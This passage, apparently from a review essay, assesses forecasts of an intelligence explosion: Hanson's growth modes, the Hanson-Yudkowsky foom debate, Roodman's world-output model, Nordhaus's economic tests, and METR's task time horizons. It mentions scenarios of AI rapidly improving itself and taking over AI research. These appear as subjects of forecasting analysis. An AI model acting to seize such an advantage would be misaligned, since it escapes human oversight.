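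Hanson's forecast depends as much on the choice of curve as on the number of jumps. A simple sum of growth modes fits the record almost as well as his preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But the sum requires an extra mode after 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years, and gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years. The speed-ups then range from about 4 to 270 times, and the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. Most of the precision in Hanson's forecast therefore comes from choosing one formula over another that fits the past about equally well.

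Hanson tested both versions out of sample by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the growth of world output over the next hundred years. Output rose 37-fold. Plain addition gave 35-fold, and the version he prefers gave 22-fold, mainly because it predicted that industry would take over in 2060. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. The forecast of weeks, however, comes from the version with the larger error.

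That version has also matched growth since then poorly. Its formula sets growth at the changeover date to the average of the two modes' rates, which gives between 5% and 6% a year in 2020, but the world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year this century. Hanson calculated the next doubling time from a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has yet observed.

Hanson's forecast also changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected a doubling time of a couple of weeks and allowed a century for the new mode to arrive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he started from the economy's observed doubling time of 15 years, expected growth to speed up by 60 to 250 times, and gave the new doubling time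 as a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and three weeks.) No new transition took place in those ten years, so all these changes come from the method.

The early data are also weak. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable". Hanson's doubling time for hunters is an average taken from a handful of population estimates. He cites genetic evidence that growth was steady between those estimates, but that evidence is merely consistent with steady growth. *Phase transitions and AGI* objects that a single continuous curve of Kremer's type needs fewer fitted parameters than a string of exponentials.

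Hanson did not claim much certainty. The abstract of the December 2000 version says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the sequence failed to continue, and Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. That is a sensible allowance for the possibility that the model is wrong, which the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks does not account for.

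### Testing abstractions on familiar cases

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two writers' posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company plans to improve them in private until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

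Hanson then gave a real case that came close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood the possibilities years before almost anyone else, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools can put a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had an excellent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

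Yudkowsky answered that it matters how soon a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He called this "recursivity" and thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's programmers got better tools each year but kept thinking with the same brains. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term.

This exchange illustrates a rule that Hanson stated later in the debate, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Because new abstractions are easy to invent, Hanson argued, people should first try them on cases they know well, and apply to remote cases only those that have already worked on familiar ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Recursivity fits both the human brain and Engelbart, but Yudkowsky knew how both had turned out when he proposed it. To pass Hanson's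 test, he would presumably have to use recursivity to predict which of several ordinary research teams will pull ahead.

The rule is sound, but it also counts against Hanson, because a growth mode is an abstraction too, and he fitted it to two million years of mostly unrecorded history. He would reply that output and population can at least be counted. Yudkowsky did try to check his ideas against familiar cases. He argued that larger, faster or better-designed brains are worth more than extra ones, and pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. This is a near case of a sort, but it only ranks better brains above more brains and doesn't measure the difference.

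### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky accepted that he had no numbers. In what he called the weak inside view, he looked at what causes a trend, asked what would happen if the cause changed, and predicted only the direction. If machines that think a million times faster than people took over the design of computer chips, chips should improve faster. He would not say how much faster, or whether the growth would still be exponential. He accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because its causes seemed unlikely to change by then, but objected to extending it past the point where the engineers are no longer human.

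Modest predictions of this kind are easier to get right. But readers pointed out at the time that a prediction with no date is also hard to prove wrong, because there is no point at which it has clearly failed. Yudkowsky answered that he could not make up numbers he did not have. This is honest, but it leaves a forecast that nobody can use to plan for an event whose stakes he thought were enormous.

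The prediction is conditional, so it can still fail. Yudkowsky would be wrong if machines took over most of the research on some technology, at many times human speed, and the technology kept improving at its old rate or more slowly. He said that he would be indignant with reality if that happened. The weak inside view therefore meets one of the ordinary standards for a forecast, that some possible outcome should count against it. But it can be tested only after machines take over the research, and everyone would like to know when that will happen.

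### Reference class tennis

Psychologists distinguish an inside view, an estimate based on the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, an estimate based on the record of similar cases (the reference class). The outside view often does better. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, which is when they said they usually finished.

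On the online forum LessWrong, the contributor taw applied the outside view to the singularity. Taw placed belief in it in the class "beliefs in coming of a new world", put that class's success rate at 0%, and concluded that sensible people should dismiss it. Hanson also recommended an outside view and warned that people always find reasons why the present case is an exception. But he used past growth transitions as his reference class and forecast an economy that doubles in weeks. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side proposes a different class and the method gives no way to settle which is right. He illustrated the problem by proposing a class of his own.

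| Reference class | Proposed by | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | taw | Many, allegedly all false | Nothing much happens |
| Jumps in the growth rate | Hanson | Brains to hunting, farming, industry | The whole economy soon doubles in weeks |
| Decades of Moore's law | Kurzweil | Several generations of hardware | The same trend continues |
| New ways of producing designs | Yudkowsky | The origin of life, human invention | A larger change than cautious people expect |

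In each row, the choice of class already determines what kind of event the forecaster will predict. A forecaster who chooses growth jumps, for example, has assumed that the next event will be a growth jump and only has to estimate its size. Yudkowsky remarks that people will know which comparison was apt only after the predicted event has happened or failed to happen.

The 0% is somewhat suspect even as a statistic. If 50 such beliefs had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The figure also depends on whose beliefs are counted, since someone who told an English village in 1780 that machines would transform the world was right. Hanson and taw also address different questions, because failed prophecies are evidence about how far to trust people who announce a new world, and past transitions are evidence about what transitions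 are like when they come. Hanson's list leaves out every innovation that might have started a new mode and did not, so it cannot show how likely any particular candidate is to start one. One could accept both records and conclude that the prophets are unreliable but that another jump will come anyway.

Yudkowsky proposes trusting an outside view only when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. This year's Christmas shopping passes this test because it is much like previous years'. Whether AI passes depends on what one compares. Hanson's transitions look alike in the size of their jumps, but Yudkowsky thinks AI has a different kind of cause, because the farmers and industrialists of every era had much the same brains and could not use their profits to buy better ones. This is the strongest reason he gives for setting Hanson's numbers aside. It applies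 less well to the jump from animals to people, which did involve a change of brain but was no larger than the others on Hanson's figures.

Hanson complained in the comments that the essay was unfair to him, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation with one projection. He regards inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thinks the important thing is how well grounded the abstractions are. He also had a causal argument of his own. In IEEE Spectrum he reasons that improving one sector cannot speed up a whole economy, because even manufacturing was less than a tenth of US output. An innovation that replaced human labour could, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages. His candidate was brain emulation, a working software copy of a scanned human brain, which firms could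 manufacture far more quickly than anyone can raise and educate a worker.

Developers have since built today's AI without emulating a brain. This counts against Hanson's inside view but does not affect his outside view, because his growth forecast does not depend on which innovation causes the jump.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky later cited a better-known source in his support, the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relation called the Phillips curve. When the US Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. The relation had held only under the old policy. Lucas concluded in 1976 that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists must model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as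 people's preferences and the available technology. These are called microfoundations.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, which relates the number of transistors on a chip to the date. Throughout the record, the engineers who designed the chips had human brains running at a constant speed. He asks the reader to imagine engineers who think a million times faster and would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours. It would be odd if they still took eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips. When he once put a milder version of this argument to Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them.

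This is a very strong argument against extending the old curve. Whether it also supports a forecast of an explosion depends on how the number of researchers changed over the period, which the curve does not show. Suppose that computing speed has doubled every 18 months for decades. This could have happened with a constant number of researchers or with a fast-growing number. The next table shows what each history implies if a fixed number of machine researchers then takes over and thinks twice as fast after each doubling.

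| Research effort in the past | Work needed for each new doubling | Later doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same | 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on |
| Doubled every 18 months | Twice as much each time | 18, 18, 18 months and so on |
| Doubled every 9 months | Four times as much each time | 18, 36, 72 months and so on |

All three histories produce the same Moore's law. The first leads to an explosion (the doubling times add up to 36 months), the second to business as usual, as Kurzweil suggested, and the third to a slowdown. Yudkowsky argues that if chips were too hard to improve for an explosion to happen, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress. That holds only if the number of engineers did not grow. He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to design just as AI took over. It would be, but in the second and third histories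 chips have been getting harder to design all along, and the growing workforce has hidden it.

He knew that the workforce had grown. He notes that Intel spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on each generation of processors, though this spending rose more slowly than the computing power it bought. If so, the outcome falls between the first two rows, and there would be an explosion, but a slower one. For example, if each doubling needed 1.4 times as much work as the one before, each would take 0.7 times as long, and the total would be five years instead of three. This is a real argument for expecting acceleration, and it rests on the measured input as well as the output. The Lucas critique by itself only gives a forecaster a reason to measure that input, which the builders of models of automated AI research have since tried to do.

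Yudkowsky's example of a causal model that worked is Enrico Fermi's model of the first nuclear reactor, which his team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite bricks in layers. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and the pile behaved as he predicted. At a k of 1.0006, the neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Someone who had only extended the graph of past neutron counts, which had levelled off each time, would have had no warning of this growth.

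By analogy, Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by how much further improvement they expect each improvement to bring: less than one (a "fizzle"), slightly more than one ("combustion", roughly Hanson's view) or much more than one (an explosion). But he acknowledges that nobody understands thinking nearly as well as Fermi understood neutrons. The evidence he lists is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain a constant number of rating points, which suggests a fizzle. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the step before, so larger gains in intelligence may not be much harder to achieve. He wants a single model that accounts for all of this, and he proposes that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves the historical record rules out. He does not expect the result to include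 a date for an explosion, which he thinks people probably cannot find out.

### Sumpter and Häggström on whether this is science

The applied mathematician David Sumpter thought the whole discussion should stop until there was something to measure. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013), he imagines a Mesopotamian who sees the first chariot and predicts that chariots will one day run without horses, fly, and drop bombs that destroy whole cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and say to get on with the harvest, so the onlooker builds a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops. Sumpter sides with the neighbours even though the prediction came true, because seeing a chariot gave hardly any support to it. In his view, scientific work requires people to repeatedly build a model, test its predictions against data and revise it, and the forecasts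 he had read consisted almost entirely of the first step.

Olle Häggström, a fellow mathematician who had published the piece on his blog, replied the next day. In *No nonsense*, Häggström (2013) separates the claim that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely from the claim that it is not a scientific topic. He objects to the first claim because a much harder task need not be much less probable. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon all 16 times he had started it. He put his chance of finishing the race at 97% and his chance of completing the first 500 metres, a far easier task, at 99.5%. He answers the second claim with the example of climate science. Scientists cannot test a forecast for 2100 today, but they accept it because they derive it from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect. He claims only that an intelligence explosion could be studied in the same way,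 and is agnostic about whether one will happen.

Sumpter replied that the data could not be used to judge whether an explosion was likely, and that he had never meant to call it unlikely. He could think of many models of future AI, some with an explosion and some without, but all had too many unknown quantities to be useful. This is a better argument than his earlier one about the chariot. The Mesopotamian's two ideas are compatible, since a world with bombers can also have wagons, so comparing their probabilities does not show that either is nonsense. Evidence that does not bear on a hypothesis also leaves its probability unchanged. In his reply, Sumpter claims only that the prediction interval is too wide to be informative, which is hard to dispute for 2013.

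Häggström's climate comparison shows that a forecast can be scientific without being directly testable if its parts have been tested. But the crucial part of an intelligence explosion forecast is how much further progress a given amount of AI research produces, and nobody had measured that in 2013, so the comparison doesn't fully support his case. Häggström accepted that the field was very poor compared with established sciences. He thought this was a reason to put a little money into it, given that climate research had at least a thousand times as much. Sumpter recommended the example of Darwin, who spent five years sailing round the world and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. After three days they agreed to disagree, and Häggström suggested that they differed mainly over how much one may deduce from little data.

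On that reading, the dispute is one of degree, and the amount of data has changed. Sumpter's examples of respectable predictions in 2013 included a person-sized robot that could walk for two minutes in a light wind. Researchers now make the kind of observations he said were missing, as in the tests Clark cites, which measure how much AI models speed up the training of other models.

### What would count for each side

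Hanson has made the clearest forecast. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will shift, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. If this has not happened by the early 2100s, his forecast is wrong. He also expects innovations and their gains to spread to others, so he would have to revise his view if a small group with a better AI left the rest of the world behind.

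Yudkowsky predicted that second outcome in 2010 and said in advance what he would conclude from the others. If growth accelerated across the whole economy, he would conclude that the invention of farming was the right comparison. If nothing happened, he would conclude that taw was right. But he set no deadline, so only economy-wide acceleration could ever count decisively against him. Sumpter asked for a solid base of measurements before any theory, but did not say how much would be enough.

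By 2013 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had given up his main claim. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave "a great deal of room for things to go wrong", but he still thought reference classes were no better. He also complained that Hanson's forecast ignored faster, larger and better-designed minds and was therefore bound to underestimate growth. Hanson read a draft and replied that people who leave a factor out of a model don't necessarily think it negligible, since every model must omit something.

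## Economic history fitted to an explosion, and Nordhaus's tests

Hanson read economic history as a series of separate exponentials. One can also read it as a single process that has been speeding up all along, as Kremer did with population. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this reading into a statistical model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). On his preferred fit, world output goes to infinity in about 2047. The economist William Nordhaus looked in recent American data for signs that an explosion was approaching, and found few.

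### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman's series gives gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, it starts at $1.6 billion (four million people at a bare subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. From the year 1 onwards, he relies mainly on the economist Angus Maddison. Maddison's early figures are centuries apart, so Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. He adopts error ranges of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 5% for 1900, and gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

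Put informally, his model is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and δ is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, the curve has a blow-up date. The 1960 population hyperbola had a B of about 1.

Earlier fits used a smooth curve and treated each estimate's distance from it as an error with no further effects. But shocks to an accelerating economy have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also slows its later growth. Roodman modeled such shocks through time with the mathematics that financial economists use to price options. In 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. He had also hoped that including randomness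 would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

To fit the model, he calculated how probable each observation was given the one before it, and chose the parameters that made the whole sequence most probable. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, if δ is ignored, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. When the model is run from 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, and the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69.

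That last figure is not credible, because it holds only if the model is exactly right. The 95% range for the median year, 16 years either way, has the same limitation as the 5.5-year margin in the 1960 forecast. Roodman notes in a plain-language companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

Roodman also refitted the model to other versions of the data.

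| Data | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| Preferred: 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| Preferred, lowered in line with the error ranges | 2050 |
| Preferred, raised in line with the error ranges | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred, but ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
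| World population instead of output | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures barely change the predicted date of the explosion if they are all too high or all too low. The date depends much more on where the data end. Fitted in 2000, this model would have predicted an explosion in 2031, and the next 19 years of data moved that date 16 years later. The date predicted from De Long's series has already passed.

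### Forecasting each period from earlier ones

Roodman also ran an out-of-sample test. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward and checked where the real figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fit included the earlier surprises. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

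If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no runs of high or low values. Instead, the model underestimated the industrial revolution and then overestimated recent growth. It looks much better when fitted to the whole record, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of paths simulated from 10,000 BCE, but that fit uses data a forecaster would not have had.

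The gap has probably widened since 2019. The straight line on Roodman's chart, which shows the model without randomness, puts world output at about $130 trillion in 2026 and growing by more than 8% a year. If output has grown by about 3% a year from its actual 2019 level, it is now around $90 trillion. As long as growth stays near 3%, each new output figure should lower the estimate of B and make the predicted date later.

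Roodman does not know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so, and points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the long acceleration to Kremer's loop. He argues that the loop broke when families began having fewer children as they got richer, and that this explains why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the past 150 years. If he is right, Roodman's curve describes a loop that has stopped working, and its 2047 date would not be evidence about when AI might restart it.

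### Reading an infinite result

Roodman does not expect infinite output. His equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly, but real inventions take time to spread, so output could become enormous but not infinite. The model also holds investment habits fixed, though people would surely change theirs in an economy that doubled every few months. It omits natural resources too. In a version with several inputs, Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier than it did without the resources, then exhausted them and collapsed to nothing.

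This simulation shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting infinity, so an infinite result is no reason to reject all accelerating models. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might boom or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a boom.

He supports this with an argument from growth theory. Robert Solow's standard model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Suppose instead that the economy produces all its inputs, including technology, and that each generation adds one unit to every input for each unit of output. The economy starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1, so the first generation doubles every input. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The second generation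 adds four units to each input, which makes six of each and an output of 36. The third has 42 of each and an output of 1,764. Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

This is a reason to expect acceleration, and Armstrong's principles require one before anyone uses an accelerating curve. But it doesn't explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady for so long, and Roodman admits that his model does badly there. His interpretation of the infinity, that the economy may boom or collapse, is also much harder to refute than the date. Only continued steady growth would count against it, and he doesn't say how long that growth would have to last to refute it.

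In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also argues that the infinite expected value of future output in his model should raise the perceived odds of extreme outcomes. The expectation is infinite because a small share of the model's paths have already exploded by any given date. Anyone who gives the model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast therefore gets an infinite expectation too. But this is true whether the weight is one half or one in a billion, so the infinite expectation doesn't help anyone decide how likely an explosion is.

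### Garfinkel's objection to the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early record shows any steady acceleration. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. A single abrupt change would explain the evidence at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman reports that published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, but he also reports that the researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

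Garfinkel fitted a formula like Roodman's to the population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth. It excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but only narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to tell from these data whether growth accelerated slowly or not at all.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that comparing widely separated dates is more informative than a regression on noisy growth rates. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have increased 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates give only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano conceded that this depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase,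 which is not far from the estimates, so the evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends largely on a figure that may be wrong by 75%.

Garfinkel also examined archaeological data that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a proxy for population. The data often show isolated bursts of growth, which the archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming in each region. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this question. Christiano trusted them less, because people who change their way of life also leave different remains. He added that a noisy but continuous model produces similar bursts in simulated histories.

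Output data do not settle the dispute. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. But De Long derived his ancient output figures mostly from the disputed population figures, using a relation he had observed in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War.

With so little data, the choice between explanations depends heavily on which seems more plausible beforehand. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it is the simpler model, and says that three separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population at the start of that period, which he regards as something of a fluke. He gives more weight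 to the differences between the societies, since foragers could not accumulate capital as farmers did, and farmers had no organised research.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, even though any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He also wanted the rival account stated as a full statistical model, including how its errors arise, because otherwise nobody can say how badly it fits. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

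*A note on historical economic growth* argues that if Garfinkel is right, Hanson's growth modes could replace Roodman's curve and would still suggest a dramatic acceleration this century, though with much less evidence, since they rely on only two or three past jumps. Garfinkel's objection mainly weakens the case for the predicted date, which depends on assuming a single law for the whole record, and has little bearing on whether another jump is possible.

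### Two kinds of economic acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asks what the economy would look like on the way to an explosion, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. He begins from the fact that cheaper computing does not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster, because people also need food and houses, and production also takes labour and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, the cheaper good takes a growing share of spending, but if it is below 1, that share shrinks, even if people buy more of the good.

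On the demand side, if consumers' elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards the fastest-improving products, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of those industries. If computing improves by 10% a year, growth approaches 10% but does not exceed it, so demand alone cannot cause an explosion. If this shift is happening, products with rapidly falling prices should take a growing share of household budgets.

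On the supply side, the buyers are firms, which replace workers with computers and software. These are themselves products, so higher output pays for more of them, which raises output again. Once they do nearly all the work, the growth rate is approximately

g = h + s·(Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output saved, Y is output and K is capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so the growth rate has no ceiling. The signs would include a growing share of national income going to the owners of capital, and a capital stock that outgrows output. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed workforce, a 10% yearly improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

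In this model the growth rate rises exponentially, as on Kurzweil's curve for computing prices, so output stays finite at every date. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Machines take over production but do not speed up the improvement of machines, so the model leaves out the feedback loop that Good described. Nordhaus quotes Good's argument but tests for a different process.

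### The results

To test the demand side, Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption, using data going back to 1929. Categories with the steepest price falls tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year. Information technology as a whole took a rising share, but its six parts showed no consistent pattern.

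For the supply side, a revised version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017), reports six tests.

| Test | Finding for the United States | Result | Growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed | |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
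| Is capital outgrowing output at a rising rate? | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Failed | |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, though the share of computers recently fell | Passed | More than 100 years away |
| Is mismeasurement hiding fast growth? | No broad acceleration in other industries | Failed | |

The last test addresses the common complaint that official statistics miss the value of apps and devices. Nordhaus agrees that they miss some of it. But if better computers were making other industries much more productive, the gains would appear in those industries' own productivity figures.

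The dates are much less reliable than the results. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%, so Nordhaus estimated the date by extending the share's recent rise from about 40% in a straight line. He thought the choice of starting year could move the date by 20 years. But the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2200. He also called the method primitive and did not know why the share had risen. In his model, capital grows faster and faster, so the rise in its share would probably speed up too, and a straight line through the early years would give too late a date.

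The final version, which Nordhaus published in 2021, still puts growth of 20% a year at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report. Roodman's date is more than fifty years before Nordhaus's earliest. Roodman's fit gives most of its weight to a rise that took 12,000 years and treats recent steadiness as a deviation, while Nordhaus extends trends from the past few decades.

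### What failed tests can rule out

A failed test is strong evidence against an approaching explosion only if the test would probably have passed if one were approaching. Suppose someone puts the chance of an explosion within 20 years at 20% and thinks the tests would certainly fail if none were coming. If the tests would fail only one time in five with an explosion approaching, failure should lower the estimate to about 5%. If they would fail nine times in ten even with an explosion approaching, failure should lower it only to about 18%.

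Good's kind of explosion is much closer to the second case. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) assumes that AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its engineers. While the engineers are human, their intelligence is constant and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches them, it takes over the work and its growth becomes hyperbolic. In an illustrative example, he measures AI by processor speed, doubling every 18 months, and starts with humans 100 times ahead. AI then catches up after ten years of exponential growth and becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

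Nothing in the first ten years of data distinguishes this model from one with no explosion. Kendiukhov points out that adjusting a constant can match an observed growth rate to any level of human intelligence, so no one can tell from the present trend how far away the change is. But he expects a real transition to be gradual, because AI would help its engineers before replacing them, and suggests that an upward bend in the trend could be a warning.

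Figures for the whole economy would give perhaps three to six years' notice of such a bend, judging by an example from Christiano's exchange with Garfinkel. Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth. Three doublings earlier, it would have been just over 1% of the economy and added only about 0.6 points, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

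Nordhaus's results are good evidence that information capital was not taking over the American economy by about 2014, but much weaker evidence about what happens if machines later take over research. The tests he counted as passed are also limited evidence for a coming explosion, because capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as house prices.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The main argument in favour is that an economy can use its output to build more AI workers, which would restore the feedback between output and labour. Rapid automation would also raise output directly. They also consider objections such as regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find most of them unlikely to be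 decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Because this conclusion is conditional on AI replacing labour, steady growth in the past does little to contradict it.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes other measurements. It shows that capital can grow at most exponentially when borrowing is limited, and it derives a threshold for explosive growth that researchers could check against data on chip factories, power supply and supply chains. Because these are inputs to AI, they should change before national income does.

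*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) returns to national accounts and finds that electrification, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper but did not raise output per dollar of capital. If AI made new capital 1% more productive each year, economic growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital, and output per dollar of capital would curve upwards. No such curve appears in 75 years of American data. According to the paper, within one capital lifetime of AI's large-scale deployment, the accounts should show whether AI is different. That would be much too late to warn of an intelligence explosion.

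## Task time horizons and the AI 2027 forecast

National accounts would show an intelligence explosion only after it had spread through the economy, so forecasters also measure the AI systems themselves. Their favourite series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's task time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, which forecasts that this growth will speed up and describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

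### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They combined software and machine-learning tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter ones, for a total of 170. They timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and used those times to set each task's length. AI models then attempted the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need more or less time, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

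A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is 50% whatever the value of b. If b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 33% chance on one twice as long. (This curve relates success to task length, and has nothing to do with the S-curves of progress over time in the dispute about Kurzweil.)

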